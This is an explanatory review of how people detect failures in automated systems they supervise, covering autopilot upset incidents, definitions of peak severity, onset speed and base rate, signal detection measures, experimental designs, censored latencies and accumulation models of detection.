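# How people detect failures of the automated systems they supervise: the effects of severity, onset speed and base rate

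## What does a supervisor of automation do, and what counts as a failure?

Supervisory monitoring means watching an automated system do a task and being responsible for stepping in when it fails. Airline pilots do it while the autopilot flies, as do control-room operators in chemical plants and power stations, and drivers whose cars steer and brake for them. Such a car counts as Level 2 on the engineering body SAE's scale of driving automation, and its driver must keep watching the road and intervene when the automation degrades or fails (*From Awareness to Intent*, 2026).

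Human factors, the field between psychology and engineering that studies how people work with machines, includes research on how well people supervise automation. Whether a supervisor notices a failure depends partly on the supervisor and partly on how large the failure becomes, how fast it builds up and how often failures occur. Researchers in aviation, driving and laboratory psychology use different words for these properties, and sometimes use one word for two of them, so anyone comparing their results first needs to check what each term means.

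### A pilot and an autopilot

An autopilot moves an aircraft's control surfaces to hold the heading or altitude that the crew has selected, but the pilots remain responsible for the flight path. *Automatic Pilot Systems Approval* (1968), a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) circular on testing autopilots, notes that operating procedures require at least one pilot to monitor the airplane and the autopilot "at all times". The industry used to call this pilot the "pilot not flying", but in 2003 the FAA began to favour "pilot monitoring". According to ACT ARC, a committee that advises the agency on airline training, the FAA made the change because it makes better sense to name pilots for what they are doing.

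The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1992), a letter to the Federal Aviation Administration, describes a flight on which the crew's monitoring failed. Before dawn on December 12, 1991, a cargo Boeing 747 with a crew of five was cruising at 31,000 feet over Ontario with the autopilot engaged. The airplane began to roll to the right, and the crew did not notice. Then warning lights came on for the inertial navigation system, which tracks position from the aircraft's own motion. The crew cross-checked their instruments and found the airplane banked by more than 90 degrees. It lost about 10,000 feet and reached 98% of the speed of sound before they recovered control. They landed safely and nobody was hurt. Investigators thought the most likely cause was a faulty roll computer in the autopilot.

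It was dark outside, and a roll of this kind can be so slow that people in the cockpit barely feel it. The crew could have noticed it early only by watching the attitude instruments closely and continuously. The NTSB knew of two similar cases, an Air Canada 747 that rolled to about 71 degrees in 1990 and a British Airways 747 that approached 52 degrees in 1989. The three reported upsets show that a trained crew can miss a very large roll, but not how often crews miss slow ones, because a roll that a pilot catches at ten degrees is unlikely to be investigated.

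In approval tests under the 1968 circular, test pilots in cruise waited three seconds after becoming aware of a simulated malfunction before they corrected it. The tests therefore did not cover the time a pilot might need to become aware of the malfunction, which was the period that worried the NTSB. Detection latency, the time from the start of a failure to the supervisor's report or intervention, includes that period.

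### What automation leaves to people

The cockpit is one example of a general difficulty. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator's remaining tasks are to monitor whether the automatic system is working correctly and, if it is not, to take over or call someone more experienced.

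Taking over from the automation is hard because skills fade without use. An operator who has spent months watching a process may have lost the fine timing that manual control requires, and usually has to take over when something is already wrong and the process needs unusual handling.

Bainbridge thought monitoring was harder than it looked. She cited laboratory studies in which even motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happened. An alarm can replace this watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. The monitor also has to know what correct behaviour looks like at each moment, which is difficult in a batch process, for example, where the right temperature changes from minute to minute. Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" to monitor a computer that weighs more factors than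 a person can, and does so faster. The person cannot check its steps in real time and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. If the owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job, it is unclear how far the person's judgement of the results can be trusted.

Her paper is a short argument from industrial process control, with examples from flight decks, and it reports no experiment of its own. Vigilance studies alone do not justify the word "impossible", because many supervisors have more to look at than a nearly empty display. The problems she listed are still recognised, though. In *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2017) grouped loss of awareness, over-reliance and falling vigilance as the "out-of-the-loop" problem, and said that the cognitive deficits behind it were still unclear after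 decades of research.

### A failure as a line on a graph

A silent failure is one that triggers no alarm or message from the system. The 747's roll was silent in this sense, since the lights that alerted the crew belonged to the navigation system. Writers on AI use the word similarly. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a study of AI incidents, defines a silent incident as one in which no monitoring alert fired and people found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint.

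Some failures stay hidden because the automation compensates for them. Bainbridge called this "camouflage". A controller that keeps correcting a disturbance also keeps the instruments looking normal, until it can correct no further. The FAA's *Improving Flightcrew Awareness during Autopilot Operation*, a policy statement first proposed in 1999, gives the example of ice building up on an airplane while the autopilot counters its effect. The pilots do not feel the handling change because their hands are not on the controls. When the autopilot runs out of control authority, it disconnects, and the crew suddenly has an airplane that is out of trim and close to a stall. Bainbridge advised designers that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

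A silent failure can be drawn as a line on a graph of deviation over time. Deviation is the gap between what the system is doing and what it should be doing. For an autopilot that should be flying level, it could be the bank angle in degrees. The line stays at zero while the system works correctly. When the failure begins, the line rises at a steady rate until it reaches a peak, then stays there.

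The height of the peak is the peak severity, the largest deviation from correct behaviour that the failure reaches. The time from the first departure to the peak is the drift duration. Divide the first by the second and the result is the onset speed:

onset speed = peak severity ÷ drift duration

If the airplane rolls to 40 degrees over 80 seconds, the onset speed is half a degree per second. If it rolls to the same 40 degrees in 4 seconds, the onset speed is 10 degrees per second and the peak severity has not changed. Any two of peak severity, onset speed and drift duration fix the third, so an experimenter cannot vary one of them alone. Doubling the peak while keeping the drift duration the same also doubles the onset speed, and an experimenter comparing those two conditions cannot tell which change made people notice.

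Aviation engineers call malfunctions at the two ends of this range "hardovers" and "slowovers". FAA (2016) guidance on approving autopilots and related systems defines a hardover as a malfunction in which a control or display goes to full displacement in a brief time, and a slowover as one in which it moves away from the correct value over a relatively long time. The main concern with a hardover is how the jolt affects the flight path, the airframe and the people on board. With a slowover, the main concerns are the effect on the flight path and the delay before anyone recognises the problem. The definitions do not give a cutoff in seconds between the two.

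Many failures are not gradual drifts. The same FAA guidance also lists oscillating controls and complete loss of function. A wrong answer or a faulty piece of code is wrong from the moment it appears, so its drift duration is zero, but we can still ask how wrong it is. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examines failures of this kind, the silent defects in AI coding agents' work.

Researchers set the peak deviation in an experiment, but in a real incident it also depends on when the crew notices and responds. The British Airways roll ended near 52 degrees because the crew disengaged the autopilot there, and the cargo flight reached 95 degrees partly because its crew noticed so late. The peak may affect detection, but detection also affects the peak, so we cannot tell from incident reports whether people notice larger failures more readily.

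The base rate is the share of opportunities in which a failure occurs. If each flight counts as one opportunity, the base rate is the proportion of flights with a failure, and most flights have none. Some researchers instead report reliability, the share of opportunities in which the system works correctly. A system with 95% reliability has a base rate of 5%.

A base rate means little without its unit of opportunity, which can be an output, an episode or a period of time. The FAA uses flight hours. In its guidance on take-off and approach, it asks manufacturers to evaluate whether pilots can intervene adequately in failures expected more than once in ten million flight hours, and in rarer failures that would be hazardous if the pilot did not intervene. A pilot who flew 20,000 hours in a career would have about a one in 500 chance of ever meeting a failure that occurs exactly once in ten million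 hours, and no laboratory study can run long enough to reproduce so low a rate for its participants.

### Size, harm and declining reliability

The term "severity" causes the most confusion. The FAA's guidance defines the severity of a failure as the seriousness of its effect, which often depends on the phase of flight and the type of operation. *Evaluation Blindness* also grades incidents by harm. It rates 83% of the incidents in its dataset as critical or high in severity, and attributes this partly to the kind of incident that reaches court documents and regulatory filings. Peak severity, by contrast, refers only to the size of a failure.

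A large deviation can cause little harm, and a small one can cause a great deal. The cargo 747 banked to 95 degrees and lost part of a wing panel, but nobody was injured. The Air Canada 747 banked to 71 degrees and was not damaged. Both were at cruising altitude, with room to recover, whereas a much smaller bank just above a runway could kill everyone on board. Size is more directly relevant to detection, because the deviation is visible while it grows and the harm usually comes later. Harm may still matter indirectly, if people watch more closely when they know that a mistake could cause serious harm.

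"Drift" also has two uses. It can mean a deviation that grows within one episode, as the 747's bank angle did, or a rise in the share of wrong results over many episodes. Suppose an AI system summarises 1,000 documents a month, and 20 of its summaries are wrong in January and 60 in June. The base rate has risen from 2% to 6%, but each wrong summary is wrong as soon as it appears. Engineers often call such a decline "model drift", and a reader who mistook it for a long drift duration would look for errors that grow within an episode instead of errors that have become more frequent.

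The two kinds of change also take different work to detect, so a person could be good at detecting one and poor at detecting the other. A pilot catches the roll by comparing the current bank angle with the correct one. To catch the decline in the summaries, a reviewer has to find individual errors, keep a rough count, and decide whether the count has risen by more than chance.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

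Suppose that a supervisor watches 500 episodes, of which 100 contain a failure, and says after each one whether the system failed. Two states of the system and two possible answers make four outcomes:

| | Supervisor reports a failure | Supervisor reports none |
|---|---|---|
| System failed (100 episodes) | 80 hits | 20 misses |
| System worked (400 episodes) | 40 false alarms | 360 correct rejections |

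The hit rate H is 80 out of 100, or 0.80, and the false-alarm rate F is 40 out of 400, or 0.10. Neither rate alone is enough to judge how well a supervisor detects failures. For example, a supervisor who reported a failure in all 500 episodes would score 100 hits without monitoring the system.

Signal detection theory treats how well an observer can tell failure from normal operation separately from how readily they report a failure. *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* explains to students that each episode gives the observer some amount of internal evidence that something is wrong. This amount varies, and a normal episode sometimes produces more evidence than a failure does, so the distributions of evidence for the two states are overlapping bell curves. The observer reports a failure whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold called the criterion.

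The theory gives one number for each part. *Mistaking imagination for reality*, a study of mental imagery and perception, uses the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z gives the point on a standard bell curve below which a given proportion of the area lies, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Half the area lies below the centre, so z(0.50) is 0. For the supervisor in the table, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. Sensitivity, d′, is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.12, and the criterion, c, is −½ × (0.84 − 1.28), or about 0.22.

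In the picture of the two curves, d′ is the distance between their centres. If the curve for normal episodes is centred on 0, the curve for failures is centred on 2.12. The supervisor's criterion is at 1.28, because a tenth of the curve for normal episodes lies beyond that point. The midpoint between the centres is 1.06, and c is the distance from there to the criterion. A positive c means that the person needs more evidence to report a failure than they would with a criterion at the midpoint, and so leans towards reporting nothing.

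A second supervisor with the same d′ of 2.12 but a c of 1 reports only about 52 of the 100 failures and raises only about 8 false alarms. The two supervisors see failures equally well, but the second wants to be surer before reporting one. Judging by misses alone, someone would wrongly conclude that the second was worse at seeing failures. Neither formula includes the number of failures, because H and F are shares of separate groups of episodes, but the rarity of failures does affect where the criterion should be.

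The formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. They also fail when a rate is 0 or 1, because z is then infinite, and a careful supervisor may well raise no false alarms. *Mistaking imagination for reality* dealt with such cases by adding 0.5 to the count in question. With 80% of failures reported and no false alarms in 400 normal episodes, this gives a d′ of about 3.9. With no false alarms in 100 normal episodes, it gives about 3.4, so the exact value of a very high d′ depends partly on how long the experiment ran.

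Both numbers also leave out response time. Complacency means checking an automated system less often than the task requires. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, point out that researchers have taken either a complete failure to detect an error or an unacceptably slow response as the sign of it. When a failure grows gradually, the deadline determines whether a late report counts as a slow response or a miss. A report after 40 seconds is a hit if the experimenter allows a minute, but a miss if the limit is 30 seconds.

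## How do experiments measure whether and when a failure is detected?

Experimenters cause the failures they study, so they know when each one started, how large it grew and how many there were. Incident reports, by contrast, seldom show how many similar failures other crews caught early. The usual experimental methods are to inject failures into a running simulation, give people a decision aid that is sometimes wrong, or surprise each participant with a single failure. These methods are used to answer different questions, and a result from one may not hold for another.

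### Injecting failures into a running simulation

The participant watches a system that runs continuously. The computer makes the system fail at a moment the participant cannot predict and starts a clock. The clock stops when the participant responds or a time limit runs out, and the system then works normally until the next failure.

Micalizzi (1981), in *The Structure of Processing Resource Demands in Monitoring Automatic Systems*, had eight students watch a simulated autopilot steer a cursor after a moving target while random disturbances pushed the cursor like wind gusts. In a failure, the control dynamics changed over ten seconds from first order, where a control input sets the cursor's speed, to second order, where it sets the acceleration and the cursor is harder to steer. The students pulled a trigger when they thought the system had failed. Each two-minute trial contained four to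 six failures, with at least eight seconds between the student detecting or missing one failure and the start of the next. When the students had no other task, they took five to six seconds on average to detect a failure.

This design yields many responses per person, so an experimenter can compare each person's responses to large and small failures, or to fast and slow ones. Micalizzi's task resembled those in Wickens and Kessel's *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload on the Detection of Dynamic System Failures* (1977). A conference paper by Wickens and Kessel reports results from only three people, which is workable only if each person encounters many failures. The design also suits more realistic equipment. Mole and colleagues used it to study silent steering failures in a driving simulator.

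The drawback is that failures become routine. The students in Micalizzi's experiment watched for failures in eight trials a day for four days, so each saw 128 to 192 failures, not counting two days of practice. The results show what practised people can detect when they expect a failure every half minute or so, but they are little evidence of how well a pilot would detect a failure after years without one.

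The best-known version is the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a NASA computer program that imitates the jobs done in a cockpit. The participant steers with a joystick, manages fuel, answers radio calls and monitors a panel of instruments. In the US Air Force's version, described by Fox, Ugolini and Houpt (2022) in *Predictions of task using neural modeling*, the panel has two warning lights and four gauges, each with a pointer that moves up and down around a centre mark. A gauge has malfunctioned if its pointer goes more than one mark above or below the centre. The pointer then alternates between the abnormal and normal ranges, so someone who glances at the wrong moment sees a normal reading. The participant has ten seconds to press the right key.

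Fox and colleagues' participants checked the gauges themselves. To study supervisory monitoring, experimenters add automation that deals with most malfunctions and ask participants to catch the ones it misses. Parasuraman and colleagues did this in experiments that Morrison (1993) collected in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program*. People who were not pilots caught only about 32% of the automation's failures, but they caught over 75% of malfunctions when they monitored the gauges manually. Without the manual condition, we could not tell whether they missed so many failures because of the automation or because the gauges were hard to read. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes, so it might not have shown up in a ten-minute experiment.

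Another version of the battery, described in *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery*, has a monitoring panel with four lights that are either on or off. A failure shown by one of these lights cannot vary in severity or develop gradually, so a study with this panel cannot test the effects of severity or onset speed.

Researchers also differ in which response they time. Gawron's 2019 review of failure-detection research, *Is Something Wrong?*, cites Curry and Gai's division of the response into detecting, identifying and correcting the failure. Pulling a trigger requires only detection, whereas taking over the controls properly requires all three steps and usually takes longer. In a 1968 simulator study by Vreuls and colleagues, some pilots responded to an autopilot failure but disengaged the wrong axis, for example pitch when the fault was in roll.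 They had noticed that something was wrong, but a study that counted only correct takeovers would have recorded a miss.

### A decision aid that is sometimes wrong

In this design, the participant sees a series of separate cases, such as X-rays of suitcases, each with the aid's verdict, and either accepts or overrides it. The experimenter has made some of the verdicts wrong in advance. If 20 out of 200 are wrong, the experimenter counts how many of the 20 wrong verdicts and how many of the 180 correct ones the participant overrode.

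Because the participant answers every case, both counts have a clear denominator, so d′ and c can be calculated. In a continuous simulation, however, false alarms have no natural denominator. Two false alarms in ten minutes of normal running give a false-alarm rate of 1.7% if the experimenter divides the time into 5-second slices, but 6.7% if the slices last 20 seconds. Reporting false alarms per minute is clearer.

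The design suits outputs that are wrong from the moment they appear. Experimenters can use it to test whether people catch gross errors more often than subtle ones, and whether they catch a smaller proportion of errors when errors are rare. They cannot use it to test the effect of onset speed, because the error does not grow within a case. They can still make wrong outputs more frequent during the session, and Tan and colleagues studied this kind of decline in reliability in an inspection task.

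People who must answer every case are probably more careful than supervisors who can let outputs pass without responding. An uncorrected error also does not prove that the person failed to check. Gawron describes an experiment in which Kerstholt and Passenier (2000) gave 30 maritime students help with diagnosing faults. Some had to enter values from the affected subsystems before they received advice, while others had a fully automatic system that gave the same advice. The students with the automatic system took more incorrect actions. They may not have checked the advice, or they may have checked it and found it convincing, and a count of incorrect actions cannot distinguish the two. To tell which happened, an experimenter needs to record what people looked at and include a group without the aid to show how hard the cases are.

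### One unexpected failure per participant

To study surprise, the experimenter lets the automation work perfectly for most of the session, gives no hint that it might fail, and then introduces one failure. This is as close as a laboratory can come to a failure that a supervisor sees once in a career, but participants in a simulator know they are in an experiment and may suspect that something will happen.

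After the first failure, the participant knows that the system can fail, so the experimenter cannot repeat the measurement on the same person. Each participant therefore provides only one result, which is whether they detected the failure and, if so, how long they took. One result is not enough to estimate an individual's hit rate, and comparing small and large failures requires a separate group for each.

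Precise estimates also require many participants. If 20 out of 40 participants detect the failure, the estimated detection rate is 50%, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 40), or about 0.08. The 95% interval runs from roughly 35% to 65%, and halving its width would take 160 participants. Estimates of the difference between two groups are even less precise. If 50% of one group of 40 detect a small failure and 70% of another 40 detect a large one, the difference is 20 points, give or take about 21, so the result is consistent with size making no difference. Even if all 40 participants detect a failure, the true miss rate could still be about 7%.

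Testing each person on several failures makes the estimated detection rate more precise, but by less than if every result were independent. Forty people who each meet ten failures produce 400 results, and treating these as independent would give an interval of about ±5 percentage points around a detection rate of 50%. But some people are more attentive than others, so results from the same person tend to agree. If that correlation is 0.3, the 400 results give only as much precision as about 108 independent ones, and the interval is about ±9 points.

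### Separating size from speed

Since peak severity, onset speed and drift duration cannot all vary independently, the experimenter has to choose the combinations with care. Take four simulated rolls, with peaks of 10 or 40 degrees and drift durations of 10 or 40 seconds. Their onset speeds are:

| Peak severity | Reached in 10 seconds | Reached in 40 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 1 degree per second | 0.25 degrees per second |
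| 40 degrees | 4 degrees per second | 1 degree per second |

In each column, the larger roll is also four times as fast. Statistical adjustment cannot solve this, because the logarithm of the peak is exactly the sum of the logarithms of speed and duration, so a regression on those logarithms can estimate separate effects for only two of the three.

The two rolls at 1 degree per second are the most useful pair to compare because they are identical for the first ten seconds, after which one stops at 10 degrees and the other keeps growing. Any difference in reports during those ten seconds must be due to chance or to differences between the people tested. If the reports differ later, the continued growth is a plausible cause.

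In Micalizzi's study, students detected the failure on average about halfway through the ten-second change, so many must have reported it before it had fully developed. In such cases, detection depends on the deviation so far and how fast it is growing, not on the peak it reaches later.

A sound design therefore varies two of the properties, states what happens to the third, and includes some pairs of failures with the same speed. It also records the deviation at the moment of each report. The time limit can also affect how often people detect a failure. In a 20-second window, a failure that peaks after 2 seconds stays at its peak for 18 seconds, but one that peaks after 15 seconds stays there for only 5. People may miss the slower one more often simply because they have less time to see it at full size. The experimenter can allow the same time after the peak in both conditions, and also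 compare reports at equal times after the start.

### What else changes with the base rate

The number of failures a participant sees is the base rate multiplied by the number of cases. In a session of 200 cases, a base rate of 2% gives 4 failures and a base rate of 20% gives 40. If the 20% group detects a larger share of its failures, this may be because they expected failures or because they had ten times as much practice at recognising them. The experimenter could give both groups 40 failures, but the 2% group would then need 2,000 cases, and the longer session introduces fatigue and the vigilance decrement.

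Feedback has a similar effect. In the task that Fox and colleagues describe, a yellow bar appears when the participant correctly reports a gauge malfunction. Participants who see more malfunctions get more of this feedback, which teaches them what a malfunction looks like, and they also get a better idea of how often to expect one.

Payment can also affect whether and when people report a failure. Micalizzi's students earned a bonus for fast detection, but one false alarm in a trial halved it and two removed it. Such a rule gives people a reason to wait until they are sure, which lengthens latencies. If an experimenter used it at several base rates, people who met few failures would have fewer chances to earn the bonus and just as much to lose from a false alarm. They might then report failures less readily because of the payment rule, even if rarity itself had no effect.

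What experimenters tell participants about an aid's reliability can also affect the results. A participant who hears that an aid is right 98% of the time may relax before seeing any output. If one group hears "98%" and the other "80%", the comparison mixes the effects of what people experienced with the effects of what they were led to expect. Participants who are told nothing have to guess, and volunteers for a study of failure detection will probably guess that there are failures to find.

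Experimenters can reduce these problems by giving everyone the same training examples, instructions, feedback and payment. They can then place an identical failure at the same point in both conditions, say at case 150, and compare how people respond to it. The group with frequent failures will still have encountered more of them by then, so a third group could begin with frequent failures and then go through a long stretch with very few. If this group also misses the failure at case 150, lack of practice is unlikely to be the explanation. At the end, experimenters should ask all participants how often they thought the system had failed.

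### Average latency when some failures go unnoticed

Suppose a participant encounters ten failures and has 20 seconds to report each one. She reports six of them, after 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 seconds, and misses four. Her average latency for the detected failures is 4 seconds. If the experimenter counts each miss as 20 seconds, her average is 10.4 seconds.

The 4-second mean covers only the six failures she detected. The 10.4-second mean is a minimum, because all we know about the four misses is that they would have taken her longer than 20 seconds. Statisticians call such latencies censored. The median is safer here because half of the ten failures had been reported by 5 seconds, regardless of what would have happened after the 20-second limit.

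Leaving out the misses can even reverse a comparison. Suppose a better display helps the same participant detect three of the four failures she missed, each after 12 seconds, and changes nothing else. Her average detection time over detected failures rises from 4 seconds to 6.7, so she appears slower, although she now detects nine failures out of ten instead of six.

Actual results can contain the same bias. Gawron reports that the pilots in Vreuls and colleagues' study missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot went dead, but only 5 of 216 in which it slowly drove the aircraft off course. Without a caution light, the average latency was 15.68 seconds for the dead autopilot and 7.15 seconds for the slow drift. If these averages cover only the detected failures, as is common, the true gap is probably wider, because the average for the dead autopilot leaves out many more of the slowest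 cases.

The measured response time to a dead autopilot also depends on when timing starts. An aircraft in calm air may stay on course for some time after its autopilot stops working, and the pilot may see nothing wrong until it strays. An experimenter can time the response from both the fault itself and the first visible deviation. The difference between the two times is the part of the latency that passed before detection was possible.

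A cumulative report curve shows the share of all failures, hits and misses together, that have been reported by each moment after the start. For the participant with the original display, it reaches 10% at 2 seconds, 50% at 5 seconds and 60% at 7 seconds, then stays flat until the limit. This flat part suggests that a slightly longer window would probably not have helped her much, but it doesn't show whether she would have noticed the other four failures after a minute or never.

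Survival analysis extends this to failures that people could watch for different lengths of time. Medical researchers use it to account for patients who leave a study early. At each report, the analyst takes the failures that were still running and unreported just beforehand, calculates the share that remained unreported, and multiplies it by the shares from earlier reports. Suppose that two of the participant's four misses were on trials that ended after 4.5 seconds. By then she had reported four of the ten failures, so 60% remained unreported. Only four failures were still running when she reported one at 5 seconds, which leaves three-quarters of 60%, or 45%. At 7 seconds she reported one of the remaining three, which leaves 30%. The estimated share reported by 7 seconds is therefore 70%, rather than the 60% she actually reported, because the estimate allows for the two failures that ended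 early.

The calculation assumes that the reason a trial stopped is unrelated to how soon the person would have noticed the failure. This is true if a timer ended the trial, but it may not be if the pilot switched off the autopilot for a reason other than noticing the failure, since pilots who do that may be more active.

### Reports that are right by luck

Someone who presses a button at random will sometimes press it just after a failure starts. Suppose any press within 20 seconds of a failure counts as a detection. At an average of two presses a minute, the expected number of presses in that time is two-thirds, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−2/3), or about 49%. This person would seem to detect almost half of all failures, with an average latency of about 9 seconds, without monitoring the system.

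If random presses are equally likely at any time, a simple correction is:

corrected detection rate = (observed rate − chance rate) ÷ (1 − chance rate)

If the observed rate is 70% and the chance rate is 49%, the corrected rate is about 42%. The experimenter can get a better estimate of the chance rate from the participant's own behaviour, by treating random moments of normal running as if failures had started then and counting how often a press follows within 20 seconds.

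The correction for lucky hits is small for participants who rarely give false alarms. Micalizzi's students averaged at most 0.66 false alarms per two-minute trial, which would produce a lucky hit in a ten-second window about 5% of the time. An individual response can still be mistaken for a detection. Gawron lists response times from a study by Beringer and Harris (1997), in which the autopilot pitched the aircraft at 0.2 degrees per second. The fastest response came after 0.33 seconds, when the pitch would have changed by less than a tenth of a degree. That pilot was probably doing something else that happened to look like a response.

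A person can raise fewer false alarms by waiting longer to respond, without being any better at detecting failures, so Wickens and Kessel treated latency and accuracy as a trade-off. If one group is faster than another but also raises more false alarms, it may just be less cautious.

### Seconds taken or margin left

A short latency does not guarantee a safe outcome. Suppose an aircraft must not bank beyond 45 degrees. One failure rolls it at 0.5 degrees per second, and the pilot responds after 20 seconds, at 10 degrees, with 70 seconds left before the limit. Another rolls it at 10 degrees per second, and the pilot responds after 3 seconds, at 30 degrees, with 1.5 seconds left. The pilot's latency was much shorter for the fast failure, but the slow failure was far safer because it left a larger margin.

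Beringer and Harris also tested a runaway servo that rolled the aircraft at 12 to 15 degrees per second. The slowest pilot took 4.88 seconds to respond. If the aircraft had rolled at a steady 12 degrees per second until then, it would have been banked at nearly 60 degrees.

Latency is the better measure for studying how people notice failures, because it does not depend on where the experimenter sets the limit. The margin is more useful for studying safety, but it has to allow for the time the correction takes, since an aircraft does not stop rolling the moment the pilot moves the controls. The pilot in the second example has 1.5 seconds left before the aircraft reaches 45 degrees, and may well exceed that limit despite having noticed the failure in time. An experimenter who records both the time and the deviation at each response can calculate either measure, and can recalculate the margin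 if someone later proposes a different limit.

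## How does a person come to notice that something is wrong?

Latency shows when a person responded to a failure, but not why they responded then. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms to explain the timing. Their predictions are similar for large, sudden failures, but differ on whether a supervisor will ever notice a small or slow one.

The four models below use the failure graphed earlier, with onset speed r, peak severity S and drift duration D. They are illustrations with invented numbers, and the deviation is in arbitrary units. They assume at first that the person never looks away and that the readings contain no noise.

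### A fixed threshold

In the simplest model, the person notices a failure once the deviation reaches a fixed size θ. If the deviation grows at a constant rate r, it is rt after t seconds, so the person notices at t = θ/r. If the deviation never reaches θ, the person never notices, however long the failure lasts.

Suppose θ is 1.5, so the person notices a failure when the deviation reaches 1.5. A failure that reaches a peak of 3 in 2 seconds grows by 1.5 units per second, and the person notices it after 1 second. If it takes 10 seconds to reach the same peak, it grows by 0.3 units per second, and the person notices it after 5 seconds. A slow onset delays detection in this model but never prevents it.

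### Adding up evidence

A single reading from a jittery display is poor evidence, and a person can do better by combining several. If the readings in successive seconds are independent, adding up nine of them triples d′.

In an accumulation model, the person adds up the deviation over time and responds when the total reaches a bound A. The total is the area under the line on the graph. During the drift this area is a triangle with base t and height rt, so the total is rt²/2. It reaches A at

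t = √(2A/r)

If the drift ends first, the triangle has an area of SD/2, and the total then grows by S every second. The response comes at

t = A/S + D/2

Suppose a person notices a failure when the accumulated deviation reaches A = 6, and the deviation grows steadily to S = 3 and then stays there. If the drift lasts 2 seconds, the accumulated total is 3 when the drift ends and reaches 6 one second later, so the person notices at 3 seconds. If the drift lasts 10 seconds, the person notices at √(12/0.3), or about 6.3 seconds, when the deviation is only 1.9. The person takes longer to notice the slower failure, but the deviation is smaller when they do.

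In this model, a person who watches for long enough notices every lasting failure. A failure that peaks at 1 after 2 seconds takes 7 seconds to notice. The model cannot be quite right, because real readings contain noise, and random ups and downs would eventually carry the total to the bound even if the system never failed. A realistic version needs something that keeps pulling the total down.

### Evidence that leaks away

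One possibility is that old evidence fades. In a leaky accumulator, the total E loses a fixed fraction λ of itself per second:

dE/dt = deviation − λE

If the deviation stays at S, the total rises until the loss equals the gain, and levels off at S/λ. It can reach the bound A only if S is greater than λA, so the leak creates a threshold without the model having to assume one. With A = 6 and λ = 0.25 per second, the person never notices a deviation below 1.5.

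The leak also delays the detection of larger failures. The person notices the 2-second drift to a peak of 3 after 3.8 seconds, and the 10-second drift to the same peak after 8.5 seconds. For slow drifts, the total lags behind the deviation by about 1/λ, which is 4 seconds here. The model then behaves much like a fixed threshold of λA followed by a delay.

### A sense of normal that moves

So far the person has always known what the correct reading would be. Somebody without a fixed reference may instead compare the current reading with what they have become used to. Suppose that this sense of normal moves towards the current reading with a time constant τ, which means that at each moment it would take τ seconds to close the gap if it kept moving at its current rate. The deviation that the person feels is the gap f between the reading and this moving baseline:

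df/dt = r − f/τ

During a steady drift at rate r, the felt deviation f rises and settles at rτ. If the person notices only when f reaches θ, they will miss any drift slower than θ/τ. With τ = 10 seconds and θ = 1.5, the limit is 0.15 units per second. At 0.1 units per second, the felt deviation never exceeds 1, even if the actual deviation reaches 100. Once the drift stops, the baseline catches up and f falls, so a person who hasn't noticed the failure by then won't notice it later.

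The crew of the cargo 747 may have been in this position when it came to feeling the roll. Their attitude instruments still showed the full bank angle, because the instruments measured it against the horizon, not against the angle a minute earlier.

With the same parameters, the four models give these detection times:

| | Peak of 3 in 2 s | Peak of 3 in 10 s | Peak of 3 in 30 s | Peak of 1 in 2 s |
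|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 1.0 s | 5.0 s | 15.0 s | never |
| Accumulation | 3.0 s | 6.3 s | 11.0 s | 7.0 s |
| Leaky accumulation | 3.8 s | 8.5 s | 19.0 s | never |
| Moving baseline | 1.1 s | 6.9 s | never | never |

### How to tell the mechanisms apart

All four models predict longer latencies for slower drifts, so finding longer latencies doesn't favour any of them. The models differ in the deviation they predict at the moment of the report. A person with a fixed threshold reports slow and fast drifts at the same deviation. With accumulation, the deviation at the report is √(2Ar), so a person reports a drift a quarter as fast at half the deviation. Leaky accumulation also produces smaller deviations for slower drifts, but they level off at λA. With a moving baseline, a person reports slower drifts at larger deviations or not at all.

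Reaction time complicates this test. If people notice at a fixed threshold θ and then take t₀ seconds to respond, the deviation when they respond is θ + rt₀, which also increases with the speed r. But it increases linearly with r rather than with its square root, so an experimenter who tests several speeds can tell the two patterns apart.

The models can also give different predictions for interrupted failures. Suppose a deviation of 3 lasts for one second, disappears for four, and returns for another second. A person with a threshold of 1.5 notices it at once. A person with perfect accumulation and a bound of 6 notices it at the end of the second burst. With the leak, the total reaches only about 3.4, so the person does not notice the failure.

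Noise makes all these differences less sharp. Even with a fixed threshold, a failure that lasts longer gives noisy readings more chances to cross it. If the chance of crossing is 10% in each second and the seconds are independent, the chance of at least one crossing within ten seconds is about 65%. A higher detection rate for longer failures therefore doesn't prove that people add up evidence.

If people do accumulate evidence, a researcher who assumes a fixed threshold will measure a different threshold at each onset speed. *Modeling driver control behavior in both routine and near-accident driving* (2014) applies this idea to looming, the growth of an approaching object's image on the eye. In its simulations, accumulation could account for previously unexplained variation in people's looming thresholds and in when they braked.

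### Gai and Curry's failure detector

In the best-known model of a person watching instruments, the observer first estimates what the display should show and then adds up the errors in that estimate. Gai and Curry (1976) proposed this model in *A Model of the Human Observer in Failure Detection Tasks*. *Psychophysical Models for Signal Detection with Time Varying Uncertainty* (Gai, 1975), a doctoral thesis that Curry supervised at MIT, sets out the model and its tests in full.

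The first stage is a Kalman filter, a standard engineering method for tracking a changing system through noisy readings. It predicts the next reading from a model of how the system normally behaves, then corrects its estimate using the actual reading. The difference between the actual and predicted readings is the residual. The residuals scatter around zero while the system works normally, but a failure that shifts the readings also shifts the average residual.

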